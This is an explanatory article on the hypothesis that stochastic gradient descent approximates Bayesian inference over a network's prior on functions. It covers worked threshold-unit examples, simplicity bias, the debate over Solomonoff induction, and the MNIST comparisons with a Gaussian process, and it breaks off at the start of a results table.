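# Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference over a fixed prior on functions

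## The prior over functions and the question it raises

The idea that gradient descent performs approximate Bayesian inference is an attempt to explain why trained neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. It compares training with drawing a network's parameters at random, again and again, until a draw fits the training data. This random sampling is an exact case of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. If training gives roughly the same results, then most of what a trained network does with new inputs comes from a probability distribution over functions that was set before training.

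A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its output. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters ("weights" for short), and they determine what it computes. Training starts from random weights. A training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of labelled examples, the training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it uses a batch of examples to compute which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples not used in training.

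Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples, and classical learning theory gives reason to expect such networks to do poorly on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical guarantees depend on capacity, which is how flexibly the whole set of functions available to a learner can fit arbitrary data. If capacity is low, error on the training set is a reliable guide to error on new data. The theorems no longer guarantee this when capacity is very high, but they don't imply that the learner will fail.

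Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how high the capacity is. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, without changing the network or the optimiser's settings. An image classifier with about 1.65 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. The same network, trained on the true labels with no explicit safeguards against overfitting, also fitted its training set perfectly, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes, a network learned about 95% of a million random labels.

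Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that even the set of functions SGD can reach in practice is not simple in the classical sense, because the same procedure also reached functions that fit random labels. This rules out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the network could express.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that read seven bits and output one. If the right answers are fixed on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, still fit them perfectly while differing on the other 64. A learner that picked uniformly at random among these functions would do no better than chance on the inputs it had not seen. Real networks do much better, so something must favour some of the fitting functions over others. Researchers call any such preference an inductive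 bias.

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the prevailing view attributes it to SGD itself. The paper contrasts this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume, so almost any search would find one. Experiments have supported both views. Many writers add that the favoured functions are the simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes of functions, and that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to good generalization. Calling the favoured functions "simple" therefore explains little until someone shows which functions a network favours, by how much, and why those functions should match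 real-world data.

### From weights to functions

To state the hypothesis exactly one has to move from weights to the functions they produce. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the move a name. If $\Theta$ is the set of possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions the network can express, the parameter-function map is

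$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

Many parameter settings can produce the same function. In experiments, "function" has a deliberately coarse meaning. It is the list of labels a network gives to a chosen finite set of inputs, normally the training and test examples. Two networks that agree on all of these inputs count as computing the same function, even if they would label other inputs differently.

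Now draw the weights at random from the initialization distribution $P_{\text{par}}(\theta)$, often a Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight. The function prior is the probability that the network then computes $f$:

$$P(f) = \int_{\{\theta \,:\, f_\theta = f\}} P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The integral covers only the weight settings that compute $f$, so it gives the share of weight space that those settings occupy. The idea that a network with random weights defines a distribution over functions predates this notation. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces it to earlier work on Bayesian neural networks and infinitely wide networks.

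The next ingredient is the training set $S$, a list of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use an all-or-nothing rule for how well a function accounts for the data, known as a 0-1 likelihood: $P(S \mid f) = 1$ if $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every example, and $P(S \mid f) = 0$ otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the Bayesian function posterior,

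$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\, P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{f \text{ fits } S} P(f) .$$

The denominator $P(S)$ is the marginal likelihood, the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. It is also the probability that a single random draw of the weights fits it. A procedure called Guess and Check samples from the posterior by drawing weights at random until a draw makes no training errors. The resulting function has distribution $P_B(f \mid S)$, and the expected number of draws is $1/P(S)$.

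For two functions $f$ and $g$ that both fit the data and both have positive prior probability, $P(S)$ cancels and

$$\frac{P_B(f \mid S)}{P_B(g \mid S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} .$$

Data strike functions out. They never change the odds between the survivors.

Nobody trains a large network by Guess and Check, because $P(S)$ is far too small. The quantity for real training is the optimiser distribution, the probability that SGD, started from random weights $\theta_i$, ends at weights $\theta_f$ that compute $f$:

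$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) = \int P_{\text{par}}(\theta_i) \left( \int_{\{\theta_f \,:\, f_{\theta_f} = f\}} P_{\text{SGD}}(\theta_f \mid \theta_i, S)\, d\theta_f \right) d\theta_i .$$

The inner integral is the chance that a run that starts at $\theta_i$ ends at $f$, and the outer integral averages that chance over the random starting points.

Mingard and colleagues normally stop each run after the first pass through the data that leaves no training errors, and discard runs that never reach that point. $P_B$ measures how much of weight space computes a function, and $P_{\text{SGD}}$ measures how many starting points lead to it. The definitions don't require the two to agree, and gradient descent could well find a rare function more often than a common one.

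The hypothesis is that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed a version of this, that SGD samples the error-free region of weight space nearly evenly. Mingard and colleagues tested the hypothesis function by function in 2020 and reported close agreement, with smaller deviations that depend on training settings. If the agreement is general, the bias comes from the prior, and SGD mainly makes it faster to find a function that fits the training data.

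### A unit with sixteen settings

We can work out all of these quantities by hand for a single threshold unit that reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose each weight is $-1$ or $1$ and the bias $b$ is $-1.5$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ or $1.5$, with all $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$ settings equally likely. There are also 16 possible functions of two bits, since each of the four inputs can receive either output, but the settings are not spread evenly over these functions.

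| Function | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Settings | Prior | After f(1,1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| x1 or not x2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| x2 or not x1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| x1 and not x2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 |
| x2 and not x1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 |
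| NOR (neither) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 |
| NAND (not both) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XNOR (both or neither) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1; x2; not x1; not x2 | four functions | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The two constant functions together account for half of the probability. For example, "always 1" results from $b = 1.5$ unless both weights are negative, and from $b = 0.5$ when both weights are positive.

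Suppose the unit is given one training example, in which the input (1,1) has label 1. Eight of the 16 settings agree with it, so $P(S) = 1/2$. Conditioning removes the other eight and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so "always 1" rises from 1/4 to 4/8, or 1/2. The prediction for an unseen input also changes. Six of the eight remaining settings output 1 on (0,0), so the probability that $f(0,0) = 1$ rises from 1/2 to 6/8. With an even prior over all 16 functions, this probability would have stayed at 1/2, because half the functions that fit the example output 1 on (0,0) and half output 0. The unit therefore generalizes slightly, entirely because its prior is uneven. Whether it generalizes well depends on the true function. If that function is AND, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, because AND outputs 0 on (0,0).

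The zeros in the table have two different causes. The function "x1" is missing only because the example allows no weight of 0; with Gaussian weights it would have positive probability. XOR is missing because no real weights and bias can produce it. A unit that computed XOR would need $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It would also need $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, a contradiction.

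XOR data, given to the unit one example at a time, eventually rules out every setting. The label 0 for (0,0) leaves eight settings, and the label 1 for (0,1) leaves two. The label 1 for (1,0) leaves only the setting for OR, which now has posterior probability 1 even though it is the wrong function. The last example, label 0 for (1,1), rules out OR too, so $P(S)$ is zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Guess and Check would keep drawing forever, and SGD would also fail, because no weights fit all four examples.

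Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between the input and the output, lets the network compute XOR. XOR is true exactly when OR and NAND are both true, so two hidden units that compute OR and NAND can feed a third unit that computes AND. If each unit's setting is drawn independently from the same 16, the network has $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible settings. Sixteen of them compute XOR, so its prior probability is 1/256, and conditioning on the four XOR examples raises this to 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that one hidden layer of $n + 2^{n-1} + 1$ units is enough to express every function from $n$ bits to one bit.

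### Updating and becoming aware

No examples could have added XOR to the single unit's possibilities. Someone had to change the unit into a different network with a different prior. The difference between learning from examples and gaining new possibilities also matters outside machine learning. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate it in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* with a person wondering what film the local cinema is showing. She thinks it will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If she learns that it is French, she drops the German possibilities and rescales the rest. This is conditioning, which applies only if what she learned had positive probability beforehand. If instead she realizes that the film might be a drama, she drops nothing and her list of possibilities grows, which philosophers call awareness growth. Her old probabilities do not determine how much belief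 the new possibility should get.

Both can happen in the same moment. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) analyses learning a truth one had never considered as two updates, first becoming aware of it and then learning that it holds. Only the second update is conditioning. Rules for the first exist, but they are contested.

Giving a possibility zero probability is not quite the same as leaving it off the list, since a person could think of XOR and rule it out. Steele and Stefánsson leave open how someone should revise her beliefs after learning something to which she had given zero probability, while *Unintended Consequences* (2026) assumes that an agent is unaware of any model to which it gives zero probability. The second treatment seems the natural one for the threshold unit, since none of its settings represents XOR. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, a Bayesian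 whose countable set of hypotheses contains the truth will almost surely converge on it, but one whose set omits the truth may stay wrong forever, and the standard theory has no provision for adding hypotheses later.

Large networks seldom have the XOR problem. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that can produce any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. If some setting of the weights produces a labelling with no output exactly on the threshold, then all sufficiently close settings produce it too, so Gaussian initialization gives that labelling a positive probability, however small. On a finite set of inputs, the support of a large enough network's prior therefore includes every labelling.

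If training approximates conditioning on a prior fixed at initialization, then the function a network ends up with was already in the prior's support before training began, and the training examples only ruled out other functions. This raises the question of whether such a network ever discovers anything or only reweights functions the prior already included.

Part of the answer depends on how good the approximation is. Mingard and colleagues (2025) allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and suggest that it probably enables networks to learn new features, meaning internal representations fitted to the data. The other part depends on what counts as being aware of a possibility. In Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into its decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A freshly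 initialized network that happens to compute "always 1" does not factor XOR into any decision, even if initialization had a 1 in 256 chance of producing XOR instead.

The question matters in practice for agents that commit to a policy in advance and follow it whatever they observe, because they evaluate the policy using the prior they hold when they commit. Macé, Clifton and Kollin argue in *Open-minded updatelessness* that if such an agent later conceives of a hypothesis missing from that prior, it should write a new prior and re-evaluate the policy, which it cannot do just by conditioning the old prior on evidence.

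## What untrained networks compute

The threshold unit with sixteen settings has an uneven prior, but it is too small to show how uneven a real network's prior is. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this on a larger network by drawing its weights at random and recording which function it computed, up to ten billion times.

The network takes seven bits as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units each, and outputs one bit. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The share of random weight draws that produce a function estimates its prior probability $P(f)$. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion draws, which would almost certainly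 not have happened if all functions were equally likely. Whether the weights were drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution made very little difference.

When the authors ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text. It fitted the sample with no adjustable parameters. If it holds for every function, the most common has a probability of about 1 in 89 and the rarest about $3 \times 10^{-41}$, a range that the paper gives as 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws give little information about probabilities below one in ten billion. The paper also confirms that the network can express almost all of the functions, so a function that never appears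 in the sample is probably very rare rather than impossible.

To find out what the common functions have in common, they needed a measure of complexity. The theoretical standard is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $f$ on some fixed general-purpose computer. No algorithm can compute it, so they used a stand-in based on the Lempel-Ziv method of data compression. List a function's 128 outputs in the numerical order of the inputs, read along the string, and cut it into "words", starting a new word whenever the current stretch stops matching anything earlier. A repetitive string gives a few long words and a patternless one gives many short words. If $N_w(x)$ is the number of words in a string $x$ of length $n$, and $x^R$ is the string reversed, then

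$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 n \cdot \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(x^R)}{2},$$

except that the two constant strings get the value $\log_2 n$, which is 7 here. Every function with a high probability turned out to have a low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### Why common functions must be simple

Part of this result follows from a general argument related to the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly programs can describe things. Take any rule $g$ that turns strings of $n$ bits into outputs, and feed it random strings. Someone who knows $g$ and $n$ can run the rule on every possible string and work out the probability $P(x)$ of each output $x$. She can then give each output a codeword, short for common outputs and long for rare ones. A standard construction needs about $\log_2 (1/P(x))$ bits for $x$. The rule, the number $n$ and the codeword together pin down $x$, so the shortest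 program for $x$ cannot be much longer than these three combined:

$$K(x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)} + K(g) + K(n) + O(1).$$

Here $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. Rearranging gives $P(x) \le 2^{-K(x) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1)}$. If the rule is much simpler than its typical output, the extra terms matter little. Putting a computable measure $\tilde K$ in place of $K$, with two constants $a$ and $b$ to absorb the mismatch, gives the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues took from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis:

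$$P(f) \le 2^{-a \tilde K(f) + b}.$$

For a neural network, the random string is the list of weights, rounded to finite precision, and the rule is the parameter-function map. That map can be described briefly as putting the weights into the network and evaluating it on every input. The length of this description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits $n$, while a typical function of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ bits to write down. So a complex function cannot have high probability, because that probability would provide a short description of the function.

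The bound sets only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function can still be rare or even impossible. XOR, for example, has a very short description, but the threshold unit gives it probability zero. A map can also satisfy the bound without being biased. A rule that copies its input produces every string of $n$ bits with the same probability, $2^{-n}$. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that any bias will take the form the bound describes. They also require that the map have many more inputs than outputs, that it be non-linear, and that its outputs not be mostly pseudorandom strings, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look patternless to a compressor. They call this last condition perhaps the least understood. The evidence that random networks are strongly biased therefore comes from the sampling, not from the theorem.

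Even a strong bias of this kind does not make a random network likely to compute the simplest function, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If about $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$, and each has a probability near $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has a similar total probability. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, describe the bias of networks as a soft preference that offsets the growing number of complex functions. A uniform prior over functions would instead put nearly all of its probability on functions that no program can compress.

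### Is it only a preference for constant answers?

A less interesting explanation would be that random networks tend to give most inputs the same label, a tendency that Mingard and colleagues demonstrated in 2019. They measured the entropy of a Boolean function, which is 0 if all inputs get the same label and has a maximum of 1 if half get each label. A single threshold unit can express few low-entropy functions, so each of these tends to get a larger share of the probability than each high-entropy function.

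The two-input threshold unit illustrates this if we remove its constant $b$ and draw both weights from a Gaussian centred on zero. The input (0,0) then always gets label 0. The number of inputs labelled as 1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. Only the function "always 0" labels no inputs as 1, so its probability is 1/4. Two functions, "x1" and "x2", label two inputs as 1, so each has probability 1/8.

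Mingard and colleagues found that putting the constant back strengthens a single unit's tendency towards low-entropy functions. They also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, this tendency grows with the number of ReLU layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled networks of different depths. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, as the networks could express more functions, but adding further layers shifted the distribution back towards simple ones.

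The string 101010… has the highest possible entropy but is still very regular. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network on target functions that all had an entropy of 1. Its error still rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which neither entropy nor a preference for constant answers would explain.

Counting functions is impractical for large networks because almost no function would appear twice, so their probabilities have to be approximated. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The network then behaves as a Gaussian process, which can be used to estimate the probability of a labelling. One experiment used 250 random settings of a four-layer image network to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The labellings with higher estimated probability were simpler, in the sense that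 small changes to an input changed its label less often. The approximation agreed very well with a direct check using ten million random draws, but that check covered only ten images.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also made a small early comparison with training. They chose one target function of seven bits and trained on 118 of its 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit. They compared how often training found each function with a Gaussian-process estimate of the Bayesian function posterior, averaging over many training sets. Because plain SGD did not reach zero training error, they used two variants: Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a method that revisits examples the network has recently got wrong. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the agreement became significantly worse when they assumed smaller weights in the Gaussian process. They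 called the evidence promising and said the question needed much more work.

### How the architecture sets the bias

All of these networks used ReLUs or simple threshold units, and the choice of activation function matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture favours functions of a particular level of complexity, which is observable in networks with random weights, and that a network generalizes when this level matches the complexity of the target function. On this view, an architecture need not favour simple functions.

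The reason is the shape of the activation function, which each unit applies to its sum. A ReLU bends once as its input grows, but a sine wave applied to a large weighted sum goes up and down many times, so nearby inputs can easily get different labels. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports that later work in this line designed activation functions that bias networks toward complex functions instead. Mingard and colleagues (2025) also deliberately weakened the simplicity bias and then trained the networks, which tests whether the prior still matters after training.

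Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have biases of their own. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's activation functions with adjustable curves, fitted the curves to held-out examples of a task, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. The gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered networks did worse than standard ones. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers are better suited to natural language than to code, and poorly suited to algorithmic tasks.

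Paren compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. The network has to learn from examples which bits count. Transformers were less easily misled by wrong labels in the training data, but they had trouble with longer parities even with a lot of data, while the plain networks kept improving on hard parities as the data grew. Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison doesn't isolate the prior, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, two standard guards against overfitting. Both this study and that of Teney and colleagues measured trained networks, so their results mix the effects of optimization with those of the initial distribution.

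The closest link yet between networks and Kolmogorov complexity concerns the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layers over and over, which allows them to run any program. Their weights can take only a limited set of values, spaced $\delta$ apart. Let $\|\theta\|_p^p$ be the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each raised to the power $p$. For functions of growing complexity, the smallest value that suffices to compute $f$ approaches

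$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \|\theta\|_p^p \;\sim\; \delta^p\, \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} .$$

The proof converts between networks and programs. Suppose a network has $N$ non-zero weights. Recording each weight's position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, and recording its value takes only a few more, so a program of about $N \log_2 N$ bits can reproduce the network. Conversely, the positions of the non-zero weights can encode a program of about that length, so a program of $K$ bits needs about $K/\log_2 K$ non-zero weights. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore favours functions with short programs, at least if training finds the best possible solution.

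This result concerns the smallest network that computes each function, whereas a function's prior probability depends on how much of weight space computes it. Musat also studied the prior, with largely negative results, by considering ever larger networks whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights overall falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. Musat leaves open whether networks of the first kind could still give a sensible prior over programs.

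Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about ordinary networks without loops. It shows that when such networks are wide, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large part of weight space. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a narrow network is related to a short program but is not the same thing, and that it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs.

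### Which simplicity?

Paren reports that researchers have not agreed on what "simple" means, and lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, how slowly the output varies with the input, the number of parameters a network needs, and program length. Paren expects these measures to agree closely on most functions, outside carefully constructed cases. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures they used correlated with one another, and that the probability of a function correlated with each of them. They say there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is one of those measures.

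The measures do conflict on some functions. The table applies three of them to functions of seven bits. The third column gives the chance that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. The fourth gives the smallest number of AND clauses that can express the function when joined with OR.

| Function of seven bits | Entropy | Chance that one flip changes the output | AND clauses needed |
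|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 0.07 | 1/64 | 1 |
| copy the first bit | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| parity of all seven bits | 1 | 1 | 64 |

Parity has the highest possible value on all three measures in the table, yet a one-line program can compute it by counting the 1s and reporting whether the total is odd. A network that avoids parity would look biased toward simplicity by those measures, but much less so by program length.

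The dispute is sharpest over a comparison Mingard and colleagues (2025) drew between the priors of networks and Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Its advocates call this prior universal because it covers all programs.

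Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the comparison adds little. Any prior corresponds to a code in which a function $f$ has a description of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so any prior favours functions that are simple in some code. For the threshold unit, for example, we can give "always 1" a two-bit codeword and AND a four-bit one, to match their priors of 1/4 and 1/16, and give XOR no codeword. The unit has a perfect simplicity bias when measured by this code.

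Advocates of Solomonoff induction answer that Kolmogorov complexity is less arbitrary than this, because switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes it by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that for any given sequence the difference can be as large as one likes, depending on the two computers. Any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of general-purpose computer and resource limits. Unlike any approximation that a computer can run, Solomonoff's method eventually predicts every computable pattern correctly. Sterkenburg grants that the match between a network's prior and a popular compression method is interesting and may be significant, but calls it only a starting point for working out which kinds of data suit this prior.

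This objection holds for the universal prior but not for the sampling results. Lempel-Ziv complexity dates from 1976, so nobody designed it to match the output of random networks, and the correlation could have failed to appear. A claim of simplicity bias is informative as long as the complexity measure is chosen independently of the prior.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply to an earlier critique by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann of algorithms that look for simple hypotheses. Louis also co-authored the network studies. They hold that a preference for simplicity has practical value but does not make a hypothesis more credible. They accept that simplicity depends on the language of description, and argue that it should, because what a learner can learn also depends on its language. For example, some Boolean formulas are feasible to learn if the learner may answer with a different type of formula,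 but are believed to be intractable if it must answer with the same type. They think networks' bias toward simplicity helps because the data people care about have structure, and that a network does no better than chance when averaged over all Boolean functions. This leaves them to explain why such data are so simple. They also warn philosophers against reading too much into "decorative prose", the loose remarks about wider significance that scientists add to technical papers. In a footnote, Sterkenburg wonders whether the passages about Solomonoff induction are decorative prose in this sense.

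Ebtekar and colleagues give the strongest defence from the side of Solomonoff induction. They agree that any prior can count as a simplicity bias, and replace simplicity with accessibility. Their version of the universal prior favours programs that are short for a computer with access to all the information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. For a computer connected to the internet, the text of *Hamlet* is accessible because a short command can download it. They measure a predictor's loss by $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the observed data. They prove that a rival predictor's loss can be lower than theirs by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant.

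The computer to use is therefore the one the learner actually has. But the theorem is about an ideal predictor, and it does not show that a random network's prior is close to that ideal. For an untrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest only that the vantage point may include common computing operations. Teney and colleagues show that it can also include information about a task. Their fitted curves carried this information from examples of the task into the architecture, and so into the function prior of every new network they initialized, before any training.

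## Trained networks compared with the Bayesian posterior, function by function

A random network's bias toward simple functions can explain how trained networks behave only if training preserves that bias. The most direct test is to train the same network many times from different random weights, count how often training produces each function, and compare these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior over functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this test on functions of seven bits. In 2020 Mingard and colleagues extended it to images, film reviews and radar data and reported a close match.

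### Counting what training finds

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The task was only to tell odd digits from even ones, with 10,000 images for training and 100 others for testing. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each. Every run started from new random weights and ended once the network made no training errors. The network then labelled the 100 test images. All the finished networks agree on the training images, so the string of 100 test labels is enough to identify a function.

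There are $2^{100}$ such strings, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and each is a function that fits the training set. The estimate of $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ for each string is the share of a million SGD training runs in which the network ended at that string.

The test set has to be small for this to work. Each extra test image divides the functions more finely, so their individual probabilities fall exponentially, and soon hardly any function would turn up in more than one run. The authors estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so if 100 images require a million runs, 200 would require about a trillion.

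### A Gaussian process in place of random search

Guess and Check could not estimate the Bayesian posterior, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. The comparison instead used the neural network Gaussian process, which is the network's infinitely wide counterpart. Its outputs, before the final threshold turns them into labels, follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A formula that depends on the architecture gives the covariance of the outputs on each pair of images, which tends to be higher for similar images. Conditioning a Gaussian distribution takes only linear algebra, with no search through the weights.

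Let $K_{SS}$ hold the covariances among the training images, $K_{EE}$ those among the test images, and $K_{ES}$ those between test and training images, with $K_{SE}$ its transpose. Write the training labels as a vector $y$ of $-1$s and $1$s. The outputs on the test images then have a Gaussian posterior with

$$\text{mean } K_{ES}(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{covariance } K_{EE} - K_{ES}(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{SE} .$$

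The small constant $\sigma^2$, here 0.002, allows the outputs on the training images to differ slightly from their targets, as they do after real training. A million samples were drawn from this posterior without using gradient descent. In each sample, positive outputs were converted to 1 and the rest to 0, and the resulting strings were counted.

The formula is slightly stricter than the definition of $P_B(f \mid S)$, which requires only that each training output be on the right side of the threshold. The formula also requires the output to be close to $-1$ or $1$. This matches training with squared error, a loss that penalizes the squared distance from the target. Classifiers are more often trained with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the predicted probability of the correct label rises. The cross-entropy experiments use the all-or-nothing likelihood from the definition, which has no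 exact solution for a Gaussian process. They therefore use expectation propagation, an approximation that replaces the true posterior with a similar Gaussian and tends to underestimate probabilities.

A further experiment tested how much these approximations matter, using the seven-bit network with two layers of 40 units, trained on 32 of its 128 inputs. This network is so small that many of ten billion random draws of the weights fit the training data, so the posterior could be estimated without a Gaussian process. For every target function tested, SGD's probabilities correlated with the sampled ones and were of similar size. With cross-entropy, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. The squared-error Gaussian process also agreed reasonably well with the random draws. Expectation propagation did badly on the more complex targets, and on the most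 complex ones it never produced the same function twice. The squared-error comparisons are therefore the most trustworthy, though this check covers only a tiny network and fairly simple targets.

### A few tens of functions out of 10^30

On MNIST with squared error, SGD and the Gaussian process posterior both put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions. Their probabilities for each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. For comparison, the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples account for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61%.

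Few accurate functions exist, so the posterior must favour them enormously. More than half of the $10^{30}$ strings get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong. To measure how the posterior varies with accuracy, Mingard and colleagues flipped test labels at random to create functions with 0 to 100 errors, and estimated the probability of each by expectation propagation. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. The estimates are crude, since they sum to about 0.1 over all strings instead of 1, but the trend spans so many orders of magnitude that a factor of ten hardly matters. They conjecture that SGD follows the same trend, which nobody can check because no feasible number of runs would reach the inaccurate functions. The measured agreement covers only the most probable functions, and for the rest the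 data show only that SGD rarely finds them.

The match on 913 functions is also weaker evidence than 913 separate matches would be. In this study, errors on different test images were almost independent. If networks misread one image in 10% of runs and another in 5%, they misread both in about 0.5%. One error rate for each of the 100 images is therefore enough to predict the probability of every common function, and most of those rates are close to zero. SGD and the Gaussian process agree on the rates for the few difficult images, and the agreement on hundreds of functions largely follows from that. Two methods with similar accuracy might have misread different images, but many reasonable classifiers probably find the same badly written digits hard. The study doesn't include a comparison with an unrelated learning method, which would show how much of the match is specific to the network's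 own prior.

### Where the agreement loosens

The comparison was repeated with other data and networks, and the table lists four cases with squared error. The two middle columns give the share of each method's probability that falls on functions found by both.

| Task | Optimiser's probability on shared functions | Posterior's probability on shared functions | Test error, optimiser / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
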